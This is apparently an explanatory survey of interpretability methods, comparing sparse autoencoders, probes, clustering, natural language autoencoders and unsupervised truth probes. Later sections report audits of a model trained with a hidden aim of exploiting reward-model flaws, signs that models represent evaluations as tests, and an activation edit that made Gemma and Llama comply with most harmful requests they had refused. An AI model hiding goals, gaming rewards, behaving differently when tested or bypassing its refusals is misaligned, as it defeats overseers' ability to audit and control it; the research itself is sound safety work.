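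Most SAE features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features, which helps explain why the best single feature did worse than a probe. Steering with these features also changed concepts other than the intended one. Mueller and colleagues raised the best feature for each concept and used probes at the final layer to measure the effects. With basic SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the effect on the intended concept was on average about a quarter of the combined effect on the values of the other three concepts. There were seven to nine of those values, so the intended one changed only about twice as much as a typical unintended one.

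Some of this spillover may be due to the size of the push, which set each feature to five times its highest normal strength. A feature could also respond to only one concept and still have several effects later in the network. When Mueller and colleagues pushed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so each feature was affecting several concepts without interfering with the other. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with four concepts, so the amount of spillover could differ in ordinary text.

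### Supervised and unsupervised concepts as cones

Another way to compare the approaches is to ask whether a dictionary contains the supervised directions, even if no single entry matches them. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, start from the observation that SAEs add up directions but never subtract them. The vectors that a dictionary with directions d₁, d₂, … can produce are

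α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … with every α ≥ 0

and this set is a cone. In a plane, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the upper right quarter. The direction (1, 1) lies inside that cone and (−1, 1) lies outside.

The supervised directions came from concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of labelled concepts and then use only those predictions to choose a class. These models' concept scores are never negative, so their directions form a cone too. Rocchi and colleagues measured how much of each supervised direction a sparse combination of SAE directions could rebuild, which they call coverage. They also tested whether the SAE's strengths could predict the supervised concept scores, and whether individual SAE directions matched individual concepts.

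For a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds, the strengths of the SAE's directions together predicted 96% of the variation in the concept scores, but the average correlation between an SAE direction and its closest concept was only 0.08. Human concepts could therefore be read from the dictionary as a whole, but finding the right combination of directions required the concept labels.

The control, an untrained SAE with random directions, had 65% coverage on the birds, compared with 25% for the trained SAE. Random directions point every way, so their cone contains almost any vector. In a plane, for example, three directions 120 degrees apart can produce every vector. The random SAE also predicted 85% of the variation in the concept scores, so most of the trained SAE's 96% did not depend on training. This difference was much larger on ImageNet, which has many more kinds of object. There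 the trained SAE predicted 71% of the variation and the random one 32%.

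## How the two approaches compare on features nobody has named

The tests in the last section gave each method a concept to find or change. Often a researcher has no such concept and wants to know, for example, what makes people click on a headline or why a model has started to misbehave. Probing cannot begin without a label. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that the difference between these two situations explains why results on SAEs seem to conflict. SAEs have done badly on tasks that supply the concept, such as detection and steering, and well on tasks where the method has to produce it.

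An "unknown" concept here is one that the researcher could not have specified as the answer to the question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

### Why an unreliable feature can still be useful

Part of the argument is that a researcher can check a discovery without relying on the feature that led to it. Once someone has named the concept, people or a language model can label the texts for it without using the activations.

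Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 headlines express surprise. Of these, 60% get many clicks, compared with 50% of the rest. An SAE direction is active on a random half of the headlines that express surprise and on no others. It would be a poor detector of surprise, since it misses 500 of the 1,000. But 60% of the headlines that activate it get many clicks, compared with 50.5% of the others, so the difference is 9.5 points instead of 10. The researcher would notice the direction, name it, label all 10,000 headlines for surprise and find the full 10-point difference.

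False activations are a bigger problem. If the direction is also active on 500 unrelated headlines, the difference falls to 4.4 points and is easier to miss. Testing on fresh labels can rule out a false hypothesis, but it can't recover one that the dictionary didn't produce. The half of the concept's headlines that activate the direction may not be a random sample, because absorption can keep the direction from activating on the most distinctive examples, and those may affect clicks most.

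Peng and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that the most important problems, such as making a model less sycophantic, involve known concepts, so success at discovery is no reason to put more work into SAEs. They reply that many fields have open-ended questions. The second is that the division between discovering concepts and working with known ones is too neat, because SAEs may also become competitive on known concepts. They agree, and cite some encouraging results. The division also fits the evidence partly because of which tasks researchers have chosen to study. Few discovery studies compare SAEs with clustering, so success at discovery is not yet a reason to prefer the directions SAEs find to the regions clustering finds.

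### Hypotheses from headlines and speeches

The main example of discovery in the position paper is HypotheSAEs, which the same five researchers developed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use an embedding model to turn each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, then train an SAE on the vectors. They use Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, to select the SAE directions that best predict an outcome. A language model then describes how texts that activate each selected direction differ from texts that do not.

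Only the second step uses the outcome, so the method doesn't need a language model to suggest in advance what might matter, and it can screen every direction with little compute before requesting any descriptions.

On headlines, the method produced the hypotheses that expressing surprise increases engagement and that asking the reader a question reduces it. In speeches to the US Congress, discussing illegal immigration predicted a Republican speaker, and criticising tax breaks for the wealthy predicted a Democrat. Across these two datasets and one of restaurant reviews, 45 of 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three rival methods. The method was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent alternatives based on language models. Its hypotheses describe predictive relationships, so they do not show that adding surprise to a headline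 would bring more clicks.

Movva and colleagues also prove how much predictive power a description can lose. Let *S* be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

S(description) ≥ S(direction) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the property)

Precision and recall have the same meaning as in the section on naming. The denominator is the share of texts that don't fit the description or the share that don't activate the direction, whichever is lower. In the first headline example, precision is 50% and the denominator is 0.9, so δ is 0.56. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the true difference barely changed. For a difference of 0.1, the guarantee is useful only if precision and recall both exceed about 91%. The bound covers the worst case, and relabelling the texts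 gives the actual figure.

The second step can also account for other variables, as in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026). If questions in headlines increased clicks on political stories and reduced them on sports stories, the two effects could cancel out in the full collection. Selecting directions separately within each subject would reveal both effects.

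Researchers can also use SAEs to compare models. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one hypothesis was that Grok-4 asks users for more context or detail than GPT-5, and the measured difference was 45.6 points. Other hypotheses concerned punctuation and code formatting. A method with no preset concepts can't select for the differences a researcher will find interesting.

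### Testing thousands of features at once

Searching a whole dictionary makes chance findings almost certain. With 5,000 regions and a test that has a 1% false-positive rate, an average of about 50 regions will appear to predict an outcome even if none of them does. That average holds even when the regions are related to one another, but false positives can then occur in batches, so there might be five in one study and 200 in another.

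Suppose that 20 of the 5,000 regions predict the outcome, and that the test detects each of these 80% of the time. It will find about 16 of them, along with 50 false positives, so only about a quarter of the regions it finds are real predictors. If the researcher repeats the test on new data, using only those 66 regions, about 13 real predictors and 0.5 false ones will pass. Roughly 96% of the regions that pass both tests are then real, but the second test misses about three real predictors that the first one found.

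This held-out confirmation works only if the second set of data played no part in choosing the regions, the threshold or the wording of the hypotheses. The second set should also not contain near-copies of texts in the first. As with probes, a new sample from the same source will reproduce that source's biases.

A researcher with little data may prefer to use all of it in a single, stricter test. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00001 for 5,000 regions. This threshold would miss many real effects. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, instead limits the chance of making *k* or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses *k*. With *k* = 5, the researcher accepts that up to four discoveries may be false in order to find more real ones.

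Carlson applies this to written answers from surveys and experiments. An existing SAE records which of about 10,000 features are present in each answer, and the method tests every feature for a difference between groups, even with only a few hundred answers. A language model then describes only the features that pass this test. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover the descriptions, so Carlson scores those separately on held-out answers. In a reanalysis of data from three economics studies, the method reproduced some of their findings and produced new ones.

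### Scientific discovery

Scientists hope that a network trained on a large archive has learned patterns that nobody has described. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on ecological images. SAE directions picked out fine anatomical structures in the animals, although the SAE had no labels for body parts. The researchers could confirm this because people had already marked those parts. This is good evidence that the method can find real structure, but biologists already knew about that structure.

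Leap Laboratories, the company where Rumbelow developed Exemplar Partitioning, sells a more general tool called the Discovery Engine. It trains a model on a table of data and extracts patterns, which are combinations of conditions on the input variables rather than regions of activation space. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025), the company's own evaluation, compares the tool with five published studies.

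The engine's models usually predicted better than the published ones, including on 14 of 15 measures of ozone. On hearing loss, the accuracy was nearly the same, at 89.3% compared with 89.1%. The largest improvement was for the strength of concrete, where the typical error fell from 3.26 to 0.28 megapascals. Because that improvement is so large, researchers should check that similar samples did not appear in both the training and test data.

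In one pattern, from people tested for hepatitis C, a blood level of the enzyme ALP between 50 and 66 units per litre went with a lower risk on its own, but with a higher risk in people whose level of another enzyme, AST, was in the top fifth. Looking at either enzyme alone would miss this. But the engine searches many combinations, and Foxabbott and colleagues show one or two patterns for each dataset with ordinary p-values, which don't adjust for that search. The hepatitis pattern is therefore a hypothesis to test on new patients.

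### A secret word in 21 models

Discovery is hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of what there is to find. One solution is to train a model to hide something the researchers already know. Rumbelow used 21 versions of the language model Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it.

For each version, Rumbelow recorded activations at layer 32 during 500 guessing games, using only the two formatting tokens that begin each of the model's turns. These tokens are the same in every game, so they cannot contain the word. Exemplar Partitioning divided the activations into 42 to 121 regions. Rumbelow then ran the original model on the same games and kept only the regions that contained none of its activations. To label a region, Rumbelow ranked every token in the model's vocabulary by how closely its vector matched the region's average.

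In 12 of the 21 models, some region ranked the secret word first, and in 17 some region ranked it in the top four. For "book" and "song", the best regions ranked related words highly, such as "novels" and "musicians". Counting those two, the method succeeded in 19 models and failed in the other two, whose words were "rock" and "salt".

Rumbelow already knew the target when choosing the best region for each model and judging which words were related. This matters most for "book" and "song", because almost any list of words contains something that seems related to a known target. Knowing the target cannot explain the 17 closer matches, because even 121 regions with four tokens each would cover fewer than 500 of the model's roughly 256,000 tokens, so the exact word would rarely appear by luck.

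The harder problem is to pick the right region without knowing the word. When Rumbelow considered only the two regions that had gained the most activations over the original model, the word was in the top four for 13 models. For "cloud", the useful region had only five activations. In another test, a language model tried to guess the word with help from the top-ranked region. This improved its guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made them worse for "chair" and "flag". An investigator would also need a way to choose the layer, because "gold" ranked first or second from layer 28 to layer 36 but below 8,000th at layers 20 and 24.

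### Natural language autoencoders

A dictionary leaves the researcher with thousands of unnamed parts. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that produces a description of an activation directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the squared error

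L = average of ‖h − R(text)‖², where the text comes from V(h)

V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a text more likely when it leads to a good reconstruction. The trained systems for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a passage. This preparation may partly explain why the later explanations can read like reports of thoughts.

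The explanations have led to discoveries that the researchers could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. Researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe to find this.

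Researchers can also use the reconstructor to intervene on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, the explanation mentioned "rabbit" before the second line began. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the activation, the model ended on "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. This edit may have just promoted the word "mouse", but another experiment changed answers that the edit did not mention. The prompt rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common.

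### What the audits found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden aim. The model exploited supposed flaws in the system that scores answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to work out the common cause of the model's odd habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method's explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

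This is a clear improvement, but most investigations still failed. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of the hidden aim. When an explanation mentions the aim, that information could come from those weights instead of the activation. The explanation would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence about what the model represented at that moment.

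Another use is to find out whether a model represents a situation as a test when its output doesn't mention one. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any explanation referred to a test. If one explanation in 1,000 were wrongly judged to refer to a test, this rule would count about 5% of responses by mistake, so the percentages are more useful for comparisons than as estimates of how often the model represents a test. The comparisons support the method, since rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to lower the figure, and pushing activations towards a direction for "this is a test" raised it.

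### Identifying an activation and describing it

The explanations often include false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. A reader can check claims about the text but cannot check most claims about what the model is representing.

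Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction rewards a text for identifying the right activation, not for describing it correctly. If the verbalizer always wrote "dog" for activations about cats and "cat" for activations about dogs, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, every reconstruction could be perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations and found that reconstruction barely got worse, which is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But a paraphrase would keep the swapped words, so this test could not detect a consistent falsehood. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness one claim at a time.

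Reconstructing a single activation also brings back the problem with averages, because an explanation may fit many activations and the best single guess is their average. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that two explanations can earn the same reward because the activations they fit have the same average, even if they are spread out differently. Their version models the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation. On three model families, it kept the gains in useful information and limited the growth in false claims.

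Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the explanations contain anything a researcher could not get by asking the model. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, read only the text and was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the text or the explanations, so the explanations are an advantage only when no stronger model is available to read the text.

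All the scores rose during the first 100 training steps, but some then fell even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the explanations vague.

The verbalizer also takes far more compute to run than SAEs or probes. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

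The method can also describe differences between models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to hide a word, and recovered the word for most of those models. Like Rumbelow's test, this requires a copy of the model from before that training.

### Looking for truth without labels

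Some methods fall between probing and discovery because the researcher has a concept in mind but no labels for it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for finding whether a model represents a statement as true, including when people do not know the answer. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

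They write each question *q* twice, once with the answer "yes" (q⁺) and once with "no" (q⁻), and record both activations. They subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" activation, and do the same for "no", so that a probe cannot succeed by detecting the answer word. Then they train a linear probe *p* to minimise

[p(q⁺) − (1 − p(q⁻))]² + [min(p(q⁺), p(q⁻))]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero if one of them is 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. CCS trains the probe without using correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was on average four points more accurate than asking the models directly.

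Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the question fits this formula as well as truth does. For example, let h(q) be 1 if the question q mentions a banana and 0 otherwise. A probe that gives h(q) for the "yes" version and 1 − h(q) for the "no" version has zero loss, just as a perfect truth detector would, because its two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

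A linear probe can find such a solution only if it can be read linearly from the activations, so the proof alone does not show that CCS fails in practice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on film reviews, adding a fictional character's randomly chosen opinion of each one as a distraction. The probe could then predict the character's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Other unsupervised methods had similar trouble and seemed to return whichever feature was most prominent.

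Clustering has the same tendency, as the example of colour words showed, but a dictionary gives a researcher thousands of candidates to choose from. CCS returns only one, so it finds the feature the researcher wants only if that feature is the most prominent one that fits.

Later work has tried to remove distracting features. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, cluster the pairs of activations and then subtract averages within each cluster. This removes much of a distracting feature if the clusters follow it. They acknowledge that the result may still reflect what a simulated character believes instead of what the model knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that a model can easily predict from one another. Training on these labels worked about as well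 as training on correct ones in several tasks, but the method could find only concepts that were already prominent for the model. Researchers still need some trusted labels to confirm which concept either method has found.

### Combining discovery and probing

Discovery can suggest a concept, and probing can then test it with labels. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications and wants to know what leads to rejections. A researcher could proceed in five steps:

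1. **Discover.** Build a dictionary from one set of applications, select the regions that go with rejection, and confirm them on a second set.
2. **Name.** Describe each remaining region and check that the description predicts which new applications fall into it. One region might seem to contain gaps in employment.
3. **Label afresh.** Have people mark new applications for such gaps without seeing the regions or the model's decisions. Compare the rejection rates.
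4. **Probe.** Train a probe on these labels, balancing the examples for related properties such as age, and test it on applications from another source.
5. **Intervene.** Change the feature inside the model, with the controls described earlier, and see whether its decisions change as predicted.

If the fresh labels do not predict rejection, the description may have missed what the region's members share. A failure at either of the last two steps is harder to interpret, for the reasons given in the sections on probing and interventions. The researcher can also test whether gaps affect the decision by adding one to an otherwise identical application, but this does not locate the feature.

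Rumbelow carried out several of these steps in a study of refusal, building dictionaries from 1,176 harmful and 1,176 ordinary prompts without using those labels, then using the labels to find the regions that contained only harmful prompts. In the best layer of Gemma-2-2B-it, 99% of the harmful prompts fell into such regions, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all of them did. Clustering the prompts by words and word pairs gave only 27%, so their wording does not easily explain the result.

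Rumbelow then replaced the component of each activation along the harmful regions' averages with the corresponding component of the ordinary regions' average. With this edit at layer 14, Gemma complied with 28 of 32 harmful requests and Llama with 29. Both had refused all 32 before. Deleting random directions did not have this effect, although those edits were not matched in size. At the layers where the regions separated the prompts best, the same replacement produced compliance 22% and 16% of the time, so testing the wrong layer can hide an effect.

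The 32 prompts had also helped form the regions, so the experiment lacks the fresh data the third step requires. But it does show that an intervention can use regions directly, without a probe or a written description. A researcher who finds a region that nobody can name could therefore skip to the last step and test whether the region affects the output.
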